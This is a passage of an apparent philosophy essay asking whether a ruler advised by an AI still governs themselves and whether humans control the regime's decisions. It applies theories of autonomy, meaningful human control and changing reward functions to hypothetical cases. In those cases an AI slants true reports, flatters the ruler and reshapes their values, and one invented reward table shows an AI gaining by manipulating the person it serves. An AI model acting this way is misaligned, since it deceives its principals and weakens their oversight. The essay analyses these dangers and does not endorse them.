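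The condition about coherence helps with the steered ruler, who may never have read a false report and could have had a real reason to worry after each alarming one. Graff would object that the AI made one kind of reason vivid, day after day, to someone committed to holding the election on time. He distinguishes causing a mood in which a reason seems strong from presenting the reason when the person is already in that mood. The AI's praise and alarm caused such a mood. It would have done the second if it had held a report back until an evening when the ruler was already frightened.

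His evidence is only suggestive. He cites a leaked Facebook document from 2017, according to which the company could tell from teenagers' online activity when they felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. He also cites studies linking social media to poorer attention and lower self-esteem, but acknowledges that the self-esteem findings are inconclusive. He describes his examples as mostly illustrative. They concern ordinary social media users and do not show that an AI adviser would have the same effect on a head of government.

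Graff also judges whole lives more readily than single acts. He allows that people may change their commitments after new insights, and says that one evening spent against one's plans hardly matters. A single decree that breaks with a ruler's past is therefore weak evidence that the ruler's judgement was bypassed or disabled. The evidence would be much stronger if, over a year, the ruler kept abandoning projects soon after the morning briefing.

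### Competence and values under AI support

An AI can also weaken a ruler's judgement without slanting the information it gives them. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that support from AI threatens both people's competence to make decisions in a particular field and the authenticity of the values they bring to it. One reason is that AI systems rarely signal when they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient isn't holding their breath and pause the scan, but a ruler reading a fluent summary usually has no such sign that it is wrong, so they can't tell when to stop relying on it and think for themselves.

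A ruler might respond by deciding in advance when to reconsider. Weimer, adapting a proposal by Richard Arneson, discusses an addict who resolves to review her addiction only if her husband asks her to. This can be a reasonable way to govern herself, as long as she could still recognise evidence that her husband had become unreliable, for instance by becoming an addict himself. A ruler could similarly resolve to rethink the postponement only if the AI advised it, but would still need to be able to notice and take seriously any evidence that the AI was suppressing reports.

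Buijsman and colleagues also cite research on fading skills. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to work unaided. Auditors who had mainly worked with support systems did worse on audit tasks than others with similar experience. Students gave better feedback on one another's work with an AI's help, then did significantly worse when the researchers removed it. The student study was short, and may show only that the students had learned little. But if the pattern holds for rulers, a ruler who has let an AI weigh every brief for five years may have lost some of the ability to weigh them alone, even if every brief was honest.

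The research on values is closer to the ruler's case. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with the help of a language model that favoured one side. Their posts tended to favour the same side, as did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and only 30% when it did not. In a study by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors in a later task without it.

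Buijsman and colleagues infer that such shifts could accumulate, and that a person who is unaware of a shift can't judge whether it fits who they are. The first claim goes beyond the evidence, because Vicente and Matute tested only one unaided task, and an opinion about social media is very different from a standard for judging advisers. Still, the finding that few people notice a slanted assistant weakens any ruler's claim that they would have noticed one.

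One proposed remedy is to give people and AI independent tasks. In one trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined the images separately, and either could send the patient for more tests. A government could have its analysts assess the provinces before anyone opened the AI's summary. This would preserve the analysts' skills and give the ruler a second opinion to compare with the AI's.

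### Pereboom's four cases

Accounts based on judgement all assume that manipulation differs in some important way from the ordinary causes of people's characters. Derk Pereboom denies this. His argument, which he first published in its best-known form in 2001, concerns a man called Plum who murders a woman called White for personal advantage. Plum endorses his motive, and can adjust his behaviour to reasons. Pereboom tells the story in four ways:

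1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly, so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and this leads him to kill.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously in selfish reasoning when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

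Most people think Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists control him directly. Pereboom argues that it makes no relevant difference if they program him earlier instead, if parents and neighbours replace the programmers, or if a normal childhood replaces the strict training. He says the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in any of these cases is that factors beyond his control determined what he did. If so, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible in the sense of deserving blame.

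One could write the same series about a ruler. An AI might control the ruler's brain through an implant, tutor them from infancy to distrust elections, or advise a party school that taught them the same distrust. The last ruler in the series learned to distrust elections from their parents, without any AI. If Pereboom is right, that ruler deserves no more blame for the decree than the one with the implant. A court could still annul the decree or remove the ruler to protect the public, since neither step requires anyone to deserve blame. The difficulty may remain even if some events happen by chance. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* notes that similar problems arise for at least some manipulated agents in nondeterministic worlds.

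### Replies to Pereboom, and rulers with ordinary upbringings

Some compatibilists accept that the manipulated Plum is responsible, provided that he meets all the conditions for responsibility. Frankfurt's view leads to this conclusion, and *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012) defends this kind of position, arguing that those who think history is essential to responsibility have not discredited it. On this view, if a ruler had an ordinary upbringing, no discovery about their parents or school could show that their convictions were not their own. The same would be true of the remade ruler's convictions if their capacity to respond to reasons survived, which many people will find hard to accept.

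Cyr allows for degrees of responsibility, which makes it easier to accept that Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript. He points out that everybody begins with a character they did not choose, so people must be able to act responsibly from such a character unless nobody is ever responsible. He sees no relevant difference between them and Beth, so she can be responsible too. But she is less responsible than Ann, because luck in people's characters reduces their control over what they do. They gain control over time by reflecting on their values and reshaping them. On this view, a ruler who left a hard-line school at eighteen and spent thirty years testing its doctrines against experience has a stronger claim to those doctrines than the remade ruler has to their new standards after a year. The remade ruler's claim could grow if they later had a fair chance to examine those standards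 and kept them.

Other compatibilists look for a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. On Mele's account, the difference is that an ordinary upbringing need not bypass a person's judgement and leave them stuck with the result. Manipulated people may also seem unfree because we assume that the manipulation has damaged them. Sripada (2011) tested this in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* by examining which features of a manipulation story people respond to, and found that their tendency to call the manipulated person unfree depended on judging that the person's psychological capacities were impaired. This doesn't prove that people are right about freedom. But Pereboom's argument starts from their reaction to a manipulated agent, and it is weaker if they are reacting to the assumed damage rather than to the lack of ultimate control.

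If we look for a difference, the decisions of most rulers with ordinary upbringings still count as their own, but not automatically. A small child has little judgement to bypass, and parents instil many values before the child can assess any of them. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, counts this problem among the most intractable in debates about autonomy. The most promising answer is to look at how the upbringing affected the child's later ability to judge. If a ruler's parents taught them to distrust elections but also let them argue, read and change their mind, the conviction can be their own. If the party school punished every question until its pupils stopped forming any, then those pupils are, as Buss and Westlund say of indoctrinated people, in effect governed by their "programmers", whether or not they ever used an AI.

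## Testing the ruler's position among other people and the AI

The dependent ruler has done about as well as the persuaded ruler on every test so far, because both formed the same conviction in the same way. But the dependent ruler can no longer find anything out, or have an order carried out, without the AI. On relational accounts of autonomy, that difference can be important. Feminist philosophers developed most of these accounts to explain how oppression can damage people's self-government without coercing them outright or impairing their reasoning.

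### Relations as causes and as constituents

Hardly anyone who writes about autonomy now denies that other people affect it, but writers disagree about how, as Baumann explains in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (2008). On a causally relational account, relationships help people become and stay autonomous, but autonomy itself consists of psychological states and capacities, so an assessor could settle whether someone is autonomous by examining only their mind. On a constitutively relational account, a person's social position is part of what autonomy is, so two people with identical minds can differ in autonomy.

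On a causal account, losing independent staff matters to the dependent ruler's autonomy only once it affects how they think, and it hasn't done so by the day of the signature. Isolation alone is not a loss of autonomy either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marilyn Friedman's view that someone brought up among other people can autonomously choose to be a hermit. A ruler who lived alone with a tablet and refused all visitors could therefore still govern themselves, at least until solitude dulled their judgement. On a constitutive account, closing the analysis offices could reduce the ruler's autonomy immediately, even before it affected their thinking.

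Relational accounts also differ over values. Some are content-neutral, as Frankfurt's account is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's classification, strongly substantive accounts hold that some choices, such as choosing to be a slave, can't be autonomous because of their content. These accounts have little bearing on postponing an election, but they would count against a ruler who signed away every future decision to the AI. Weakly substantive accounts require people to have certain attitudes towards themselves, such as self-respect, but don't restrict what they choose.

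### Oshana and power over one's own life

Marina Oshana's account is constitutive. Her examples, which Rubel, Castro and Pham recount in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (2021), include people who accept their own subordination without any defect in their thinking. One is a wife who chooses to be the "angel of the house". She has reflected on her values and finds the life wholly gratifying, but she has no say in the family's finances or other important decisions and has never acquired the skills or contacts that would let her change her situation. Oshana concludes that the wife is not autonomous. She does count as autonomous a successful professional with her own money who longs to defer to a controlling partner. The professional's independent life doesn't fit her deepest values, but she has the power to direct it.

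To be independent in Oshana's sense, people need some basic security, and they must not rely for money on anyone who can cut them off arbitrarily. They must not risk reprisal when they pursue aims that more powerful people dislike, and misinformation must not curtail their control over their lives. Oshana draws here on Philip Pettit's idea of republican freedom, on which people are unfree if others have the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if nobody does. Rubel and colleagues illustrate this with the New York police, who stopped people in the street over 4.4 million times between 2004 and 2012. Most stops were short, but officers often made them without adequate grounds, so residents, especially Black and Hispanic residents, were constantly exposed to arbitrary power.

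The dependent ruler's AI could withhold a report or block an order, though it has done neither, and the ruler would have no independent way to discover the missing report or get round the refusal. Commanding a large army doesn't help if every command has to pass through the system that the ruler would need to overrule. On Oshana's account this ruler probably lacks autonomy. Having approved the closures themselves would not change that, since the wife also chose her life and still lacks autonomy on this account.

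One could object that Oshana was concerned with people and institutions that might impose their will on someone, and an AI may be neither. If a company or a minister can change what the AI reports, the ruler depends on them and the condition applies directly. If nobody can, the ruler might seem more like a pilot, who depends on an altimeter but is hardly subject to it. The comparison fails if the AI pursues aims that conflict with the ruler's, because an altimeter has no aims. Someone may also lack autonomy without being subject to another person. Joseph Raz, whose view of options Oshana largely follows, imagines a woman on a desert island whom a wild animal hounds day after day. Although no human being took away her options, she has so few that she isn't autonomous.

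A more practical objection is that every ruler depends on other people for information and for carrying out orders. But officials are usually numerous. They disagree and compete with one another, and a ruler can dismiss one and ask another. It is sensible to treat dependence as a matter of degree, measured by how long the ruler would need to replace the AI. A ruler who could have a working office ready in a fortnight is much less dependent than one who would need two years.

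The persuaded and consenting rulers meet Oshana's condition. It is less clear whether the steered and remade rulers do. They kept their staff and could have checked what the AI told them, so they had the power that the dependent ruler lacks. They fail the condition only if a slanted selection of true reports counts as misinformation. It probably should, since it took away their control over the decision just as a false report would have.

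### Benson and the sense of one's own worth

Paul Benson's best-known example is an excitable and imaginative woman prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician, treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts him, and the medical establishment of the time supports him, so she comes to believe that she is unstable. She can still reason well, but she no longer thinks her judgement is worth anything. Benson concludes that people are autonomous only if they regard themselves as competent and worthy to answer for what they do.

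None of the five rulers is in the wife's position, but an AI could easily put one there. Suppose its forecasts are nearly always better than the ruler's, and it politely points this out each time. The ruler can reasonably defer to it about the risk of fighting. After a year, however, they also stop thinking that the choice between elections and public order is theirs to make, and they sign because they no longer feel entitled to a view. The AI need not have lied or hidden anything. Its good record affects the ruler in the same way that the husband's medical authority affected his wife. On Benson's account, an honest and very capable adviser could therefore do more damage than a flatterer.

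Flattery has the opposite effect. The AI praised the steered, remade and consenting rulers for months, so all three would easily meet Benson's condition. Carolyn McLeod holds that autonomy requires justified trust in oneself, and that this trust isn't justified if people overestimate their competence. A flattered ruler might therefore fail McLeod's condition. An assessor could test this by comparing the ruler's past predictions with what happened. But this makes autonomy depend partly on how good someone's judgement is, which anyone who thinks Othello's killing of Desdemona was his own act will hesitate to accept.

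Benson does not claim that a sense of worth is enough, and notes in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* (2011) that people can see themselves as fit to answer for their actions without being disposed to hold themselves fully answerable. A flattered ruler may be like this, confident that they could justify the decree to anybody but also sure that they don't have to.

### Westlund and readiness to answer

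Andrea Westlund's main condition for being self-governing is a disposition to hold oneself answerable to others. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place in their community. Only one is prepared to respond to other people's criticisms, even if she finds them unconvincing, and Westlund counts only her as self-governing. The condition is constitutively relational, because holding oneself answerable means seeing oneself as a possible partner in a discussion. It is also content-neutral, since it doesn't matter which way of life the woman defends.

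A person can produce answers without holding herself answerable. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, allows that a deeply deferential person may be capable of constructing arguments and dealing with objections, but she feels no obligation to do so. She hears each challenge as addressed through her to the person she defers to. A ruler could treat an AI this way. When asked why the election can't go ahead, they might reply that the AI has looked into it, then pass the question to the tablet. Fluent answers at press conferences are therefore weak evidence that a ruler holds themselves answerable, particularly if the AI drafted them.

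Westlund thinks answerability involves some humility, by which she means being open to finding that one cannot defend a commitment. Too much confidence can undermine autonomy, as can too little. The remade ruler, who thinks a strong leader should not hear anything that weakens their resolve, probably has too much, and meets Benson's condition but not Westlund's.

Critics object that her condition is too easy to meet, because people who have thoroughly absorbed an ideology are often eager to defend it. The remade ruler might enjoy debating journalists. Westlund can reply that eagerness is not enough. She says that a character invented by another philosopher, James Rocha, is in the grip of his values because he cannot consider that they might be mistaken. A ruler whom no conceivable argument could unsettle would fail the condition for the same reason, even after winning every debate.

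The persuaded ruler passes, because they took the argument to an old rival. The steered ruler probably passes too. Westlund distinguishes people who are answerable but unchallenged from people who are not answerable at all, and the steered ruler fits the first description, because they still believe in hearing both sides even though they heard only one. The dependent ruler also passes, though in future they will meet only the challenges that the AI lets through. The consenting ruler is harder to judge. They would discuss the danger in the provinces with anyone, but they arranged to stop feeling the force of one criticism, that they were breaking a promise. If a voter raised that criticism now, the ruler would pass if they still thought they owed the voter an explanation, but not if they merely had one ready.

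### Advisers, critics and doing without the AI

A ruler with a dozen advisers may still have only one source of information if all twelve read the same AI's summaries. To check for this, an assessor should take a few claims that influenced the ruler, trace each one back to whoever observed the facts, and see whether any reached the ruler without passing through the AI.

It is harder to establish whether people can contradict the ruler safely, because anyone too frightened to do so is probably too frightened to admit it. It is better to find the last five people who contradicted the ruler and check what jobs they have now than to ask people whether they feel safe. To test Westlund's condition, the assessor also needs to know how the ruler responded to the criticism. Some rulers let a critic speak at every meeting but never reply to her. She is safe, but these rulers do not seem to hold themselves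 answerable to her or anyone else.

The ruler must also be able to dismiss the AI in practice. A legal power to cancel the contract means little if nobody knows how to pay the army without it. The government could switch the system off for a week and see whether reports still arrive from the provinces and orders still reach them. If officials consider even this too dangerous to try, that is strong evidence that the government depends on the AI. Even if the civil service could manage without it, a ruler who can't face a cabinet meeting without the AI may have lost the confidence that Benson requires.

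### Rulers who dominate others

These theories grew out of examples of wives, serfs and slaves, but they can apply even to a head of government, who usually holds the power in such relationships and can have other people arrested. Power over others is different from power over one's own affairs. A ruler can hold millions of people in subjection while a single system determines what the ruler learns. Oshana's condition makes no exception for people who dominate others.

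The ruler's power changes which objections matter. Critics of accounts like Oshana's say it is disrespectful to tell a thoughtful woman in a patriarchal community that her way of life isn't autonomous. Few people would worry much about disrespecting an autocrat. The greater worry is that judging the ruler not to be autonomous could give the ruler an excuse or a rival a pretext. A minister who had quietly cut the ruler off from other advisers could cite the ruler's dependence as grounds for taking over.

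Dependence may be a weaker excuse than it looks. Stoljar argues in *Answerability* (2018) that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy. If she is right, a dependent ruler who would still defend the decree to its critics could be responsible for it despite lacking autonomy.

Suppose an autocrat has ruled securely for twenty years without a parliament, independent courts or a free press. By Oshana's condition, they control their own life to an unusual degree, unless frightened aides have been lying to them all along. In that case, they may have lacked autonomy before any AI arrived. An autocrat would normally meet Benson's condition as well, since Benson allows for people whose sense of worth is far from egalitarian.

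Westlund's condition depends on the autocrat's attitude rather than on the country's institutions. Nobody could force this autocrat to explain a decision, but they might still have held themselves to explaining it, perhaps by reading exiles' pamphlets and drafting replies in private. An elected president can take questions every week without feeling that they owe anybody an answer. Westlund even allows for people who resent the idea of owing a response, as long as they hold themselves answerable for that view. An autocrat who would argue for autocracy with a critic, and could imagine losing the argument, may be self-governing. If they jailed every critic and never thought a criticism called for a reply, they were never self-governing, so the AI can't have deprived them of it.

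An assessor therefore needs to know what the ruler was like before the AI, as well as what they are like now. Otherwise, the assessor might blame the AI for the effects of twenty years of absolute power.

It may seem strange to conclude that the most powerful person in a country never governed themselves, and one could suspect Westlund of presenting a democratic virtue as part of autonomy. She says that her condition comes from the structure of practical reasoning, not from a vision of the good life. But Benson points out that people who hold themselves answerable must have some idea of which challenges are legitimate, and that people disagree substantively about this. An autocrat might sincerely answer only to God, or only to two surviving comrades from the revolution. Westlund replies that the standard for a legitimate challenge is itself open to argument. An assessor could then fairly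 ask whether the autocrat would defend excluding everyone else, though few autocrats have had to do so in public.

### Counting machines among the relations that matter

An autocrat surrounded by frightened aides might hear more objections from a chatbot than from the cabinet. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, argue that machines can be among the relationships that support a person's autonomy, especially if the people around that person are oppressive or unhelpful. They give the example of a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion but fears that her family and most of her friends would reject her for considering it. A chatbot could help her think about what she wants, plan her finances and find safe clinics. She would be better able to separate her own preferences from her neighbours' expectations.

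Kempt and colleagues use decision theory to describe this kind of support. They treat a decision as a table of options and possible circumstances, in which the person estimates how likely each circumstance is and how much they would value each result. Their example is someone who thinks they have a 20% chance of health problems and is choosing an insurance plan:

| Option | Value if ill | Value if healthy | Expected value |
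|---|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The expected value is the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, so this person should go without insurance. Kempt and colleagues say a machine can support autonomy by helping someone fill in the table accurately, for instance by correcting a poor understanding of small risks. They contrast this with removing options or changing the payoffs through incentives.

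The contrast is not quite enough to identify steering. If an adviser convinced the same person that the chance of illness was 60%, premium insurance would score highest, at 4.8 against 4.4 for basic cover and 4 for none, even though the adviser had removed no options and left the person's values alone. The steered ruler's AI did much the same with the risk of fighting. Kempt and colleagues also require the finished table to be a well-reasoned representation of what the person believes and values, which excludes the steered ruler's case. But applying this requirement depends on someone checking the probabilities, and the dependent ruler has nobody who can do that.

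They themselves conclude that people cannot blame machines for mistakes, and that machines are not trustworthy in the way a person can be because they lack genuine agency and interests. They accept that machines can improve human relationships but say that "we should not automate our relations". *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) adds that an AI assistant, unlike a human one, has no position of its own and exists only in relation to the user's position. It also discusses a proposal that assistants should avoid actions that would surprise their users. That rule is sensible for tasks such as booking restaurants, but a ruler's critic should surprise the ruler fairly often.

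These points support the objection that a ruler's relation to an AI shouldn't count among the relations that matter, because an AI cannot hold anyone answerable. It can ask why the ruler is breaking a promise, but nobody made the promise to it and it doesn't have to live under the decree, so it lacks the claim to an explanation that a voter in one of the provinces has. An AI that controlled the payroll could force the ruler to explain themselves, but this would be coercion, not the legitimate challenge Westlund has in mind.

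AI criticism can still be useful despite this objection, because Westlund's condition concerns the ruler's disposition, not the source of the challenge. A ruler can feel that they owe their citizens a reply to an objection whether it came from a novel or a chatbot. The AI can supply objections as long as the ruler believes they owe the answers to other people. A ruler who argues only with the AI, and closes the conversation when it becomes tiresome, isn't answering to anybody.

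### Being autonomous and being well placed

The standard criticism of constitutive accounts is that they confuse being autonomous with being in a good social position. Baumann asks whether Oshana has merely redescribed positive freedom, the actual ability to do what one wants. If so, the word "autonomy" adds nothing. Christman objects that Oshana's account builds in an egalitarian ideal that some people reasonably reject. Diana Meyers points to people who thrive on resisting the norms that constrain them. A dependent ruler who tried every week to rebuild an independent office, and always failed, would be in a bad social position but would seem to govern themselves as vigorously as anyone.

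Defenders such as Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, continue to answer these charges. Oshana replies that governing is something a person does, and nobody does it without power. An exiled king may have excellent policies for his country, but he does not govern it. Similarly, a person with a well-ordered mind and no control over their circumstances has views about their life but does not run it. Her critics can answer that the self in "self-government" is a person's will, not their circumstances, and the analogy with the king doesn't settle who is right.

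Baumann suggests that the disagreement partly depends on why someone wants to know. Catriona Mackenzie takes a related approach by dividing autonomy into three dimensions, which Marway sets out in *How Progressive Are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy* (2024). Self-determination covers a person's freedoms and opportunities, self-governance covers their inner skills and capacities, and self-authorization covers their standing as someone who can answer for themselves. On this view, Oshana and Christman describe different dimensions, and the dependent ruler could do well on Christman's but badly on Oshana's. It remains unclear whether someone who lacks one dimension is autonomous overall.

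Oshana's account is about whole persons, so it is better suited to judging whether the ruler is still in a position to govern than whose decision the decree was. The dependent ruler made up their mind while the analysis offices were open and the officials were still there to argue with. If the offices had closed a week after the ruler signed the decree instead of before, nobody would think the decree any more or less the ruler's own.

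## Testing whether humans control the regime's decisions

Voters in the two provinces may care less about whether the ruler is autonomous than about whether any human being decides when they vote. Someone who says that humans control the government could mean any of four things:

1. a human has the formal authority to make its decisions;
2. a human can stop or reverse its decisions;
3. its decisions depend on what one or more humans want;
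4. an investigator can trace its decisions to a human who understands the system behind them.

All five rulers have formal authority because they hold the same lawful office, but a ruler who signed whatever the AI put in front of them would have it too. A human-controlled regime is therefore defined, regardless of titles, as one whose decisions depend on human aims and can be corrected by humans. A regime can meet either condition without the other. Tracing helps identify the humans concerned, which matters a great deal for holding them responsible.

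### Stopping and reversing decisions

Being able to refuse a decision can give a ruler very little control over it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that people can be present when a machine acts, and even be able to intervene, without being in control. They may lack information or options, or influence only the less important parts of the process. The steered ruler could have refused to sign the decree, but did not know how the AI chose the reports that made refusing seem reckless.

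*Human Control* (2023), a paper on shutting down AI systems, compares systems that stop when a person tells them to with systems that stop on their own when they should. Relying on a person's instructions preserves human autonomy better but takes more oversight, because somebody has to notice when to give the instruction. The paper calls this noticing vigilance and defines it partly in terms of the person's true values. The steered ruler could have revoked the decree at any time but lacked vigilance, because without the calm reports they never saw a reason to revoke it. The definition is harder to apply to the remade ruler, because it isn't clear whether their true values are the ones they had at the start of the year or the ones they have now. The dependent ruler might be perfectly vigilant and realise within a day that the decree was a mistake, but the order to revoke it would have to go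 through the AI.

Whether anyone can reverse the decree also depends on the date. One order might restore the election a week after the signature, but it may be too late a month before the original polling day, with no ballots printed and no candidates registered. An assessor should work out when the last practical chance to restore the election passed and who could have taken it, whether the ruler or someone else. If a court could have annulled the decree in time, and its judges did not get all their information from the same AI, humans could still have stopped the decision.

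### Tracking and tracing

Even a working veto doesn't establish where the decisions come from. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed an account of what they call meaningful human control for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, but apply it to a whole system of people and machines instead of one person's mind. They set two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

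A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons had been different, the system would have acted differently. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. In one example, somebody watches Roger Federer about to win a Wimbledon final, goes to make coffee, comes back to see him serving for the match, and switches off the television, believing he will win. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the end of the previous year's final. Federer goes on to win, so the viewer's belief is true, but they would have believed it even if he had lost.

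Good results therefore don't prove that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very accurately by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. An AI that recommended postponing elections whenever the ruler's party was behind in the polls would have the same fault, even in a year when fighting really was likely.

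The relevant reasons must be human, but they can be those of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the ruler's. They can also be bad reasons. A commander may know that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and use it for an unlawful attack anyway, because of the advantage it brings. The commander still has meaningful control over the weapon, and is to blame for the attack.

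The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the AI's developers know that it tends to overemphasize whatever alarms a ruler, but assume that rulers check their facts. The ruler accepts full responsibility for the decree but overestimates how balanced the AI's summaries are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap between a weapon's programmers and the commanders who use it, and conclude that nobody meets the condition in such a case.

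They require considerable understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. These considerations include the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether the general's staff could switch it off at once. A ruler would need to know comparable things about an AI adviser, such as what kinds of report it tends to leave out. The persuaded ruler, who has independent staff, could probably find out, but the dependent ruler would have to ask the AI.

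Investigators should trace where the ruler's options came from, as well as who chose among them. In one philosophical example, a captain threatens to shoot a whole group of prisoners unless a man called Jim picks one of them to die. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that responsibility for the threat lies with the captain, who set up Jim's choice. If an AI drew up the three options on the ruler's desk, investigators should trace them to the AI, and then to any human who decided how it should draw up options. If no human did, the options trace back only to the AI.

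### When the AI shapes the aims it serves

The tracking condition is too easy to satisfy if the AI has shaped the reasons it then responds to. On the day of the signature, the steered ruler wants to postpone the election, and the AI drafts the decree. Suppose the AI would have drafted orders to open the polling stations if the ruler had asked for the vote to go ahead. Its work then varies with the ruler's wishes, as the condition requires, even though the AI spent a year producing the ruler's wish to postpone.

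*Meaningful human control* (2021) compares tracking to the way mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the room's temperature. A steered ruler's decisions also match the ruler's will, but only because the AI has shaped that will to fit the decisions, as if a heater warmed the room to match the thermometer's reading. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the purpose of tracking as finding the human will behind a complex chain of systems. An investigator who followed the chain back from a decree would find the ruler's will and might stop there, without discovering that the AI had shaped it.

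Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that fail the tracing condition to brainwashed or indoctrinated people, who respond to somebody's reasons but not to their own. But their definition of the condition requires only that some human be able to understand the system and their own responsibility for it. The remade ruler could meet it by reading the logs, understanding exactly what the AI did, and gladly accepting responsibility. To exclude this case, one has to add a requirement about where the ruler's reasons came from, or choose different reasons for the AI to track.

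*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proximal reasons, which concern a particular action, from distal reasons, such as long-term plans, values and the duties of a role. In its example, the head of a research group is committed to supervising students well and has an AI agent that handles her correspondence and declines meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week they fall disproportionately on students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. The agent has tracked her proximal reasons but not her distal ones. The steered ruler's AI did something similar. An official could have defended its choice of reports on almost any single morning, but over a year those choices defeated the ruler's commitment to hearing both sides. An assessor could therefore deny that the AI tracked the steered ruler's reasons. That argument doesn't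 apply to the remade ruler, who has given up the commitment.

Veluwenkamp (2022) proposes a stronger remedy in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. As Baum and colleagues explain it, a system should track normative reasons, which really count for or against an action, rather than motivating reasons, which are the considerations people take themselves to be acting on. An AI that describes the provinces as dangerous can make a ruler afraid of fighting without making the provinces any more dangerous. If it led the ruler to postpone an election that was safe to hold, it would fail this version of the condition, whatever the ruler had come to want.

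Veluwenkamp recognised the difficulty that some normative reasons apply to everybody, so a system that tracks them isn't tracking any particular person's reasons. An AI could respond perfectly to the needs of the provinces while ignoring every human in the government. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from a person's role. On this view, if a head of government has a duty to hold elections on time, that duty comes with the office and remains even if an AI has persuaded the ruler not to care about it.

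This standard covers both the steered ruler and the remade one. But an AI could meet it by doing what the office requires against the officeholder's wishes, and whoever interpreted those requirements would have the real power. The standard is good for judging whether an AI served the office, but for humans to control the regime, somebody's actual aims must also affect its decisions.

### Serving initial, current or final aims

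In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show mathematically why the time at which one measures a person's aims matters. Engineers usually describe an AI's task with one fixed reward function, a rule that scores what happens by how much the person wants it. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the reward function can change. The world is in a state s, and the person has a state of mind θ, which includes their beliefs, preferences, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. When the AI takes an action a, the probability that the world and the person move to new states s′ and θ′ is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the action can change the person's state of mind as well as the world. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so the same action can score differently under different states of mind.

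In their example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it showed him some, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. No way for the AI to behave is best by both his current standards and the ones he would then have.

One can model the remade ruler in the same way, with invented figures. Each month the AI gives either balanced or slanted briefings. The ruler begins the year with their old standards, by which a balanced month is worth 10 and a slanted month −100. For simplicity, suppose that one slanted month gives them new standards, by which a slanted month is worth 100 and a balanced month −100, and that one balanced month restores the old standards.

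| Aims the AI serves | Twelve balanced months | Twelve slanted months |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 120 | −1,200 |
| Current | 120 | 1,000 |
| Final | 120 | 1,200 |

An AI that serves the ruler's current aims scores each month by the standards the ruler has when that month begins. Slanted briefings lose 100 points in the first month, when the ruler still has the old standards, and gain 100 in each of the other eleven. The AI therefore does best by changing the ruler's standards, as does one that serves the ruler's final aims. Only an AI that serves the ruler's initial aims keeps the briefings balanced.

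The result also depends on how far ahead the AI plans. By the ruler's current aims, two months of slanted briefings are worth nothing and two months of balanced briefings are worth 20, so an AI that planned only two months ahead would keep the briefings balanced. Over three months, slanted briefings are worth 100 and balanced ones 30, so the AI would slant them. An AI that served the ruler's final aims would slant the briefings even if it planned only one month ahead.

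Carroll and colleagues argue that common ways of training AI resemble the objectives that reward influence. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time is close to serving current aims. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers is close to serving final aims, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. A government that judged its AI adviser by how satisfied the ruler was at the end of the year would make the same mistake.

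Serving initial aims would have failed the persuaded ruler, even though it looks safer. That ruler heard the objections and decided, for good reasons, to postpone the election, but the AI would have kept working to hold it on time. Someone must also choose the date at which aims count as initial. If they recorded the remade ruler's aims after the slanted briefings had changed them, the AI would treat the new standards as the original ones and try to preserve them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking the ruler again later may not help, because they may just repeat the aims the AI has preserved.

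They compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One cautious objective allows the AI to influence a person only if, in every state of mind they could reach, they would rate the result as no worse than the AI doing nothing. This rules out the slanted briefings, because they are terrible by the ruler's old standards. It might allow open argument, if a ruler who wanted the election on time would still be glad to hear the case for delay. But in many situations, whatever the AI does, the person would object in some state of mind they could reach, so the AI may do nothing.

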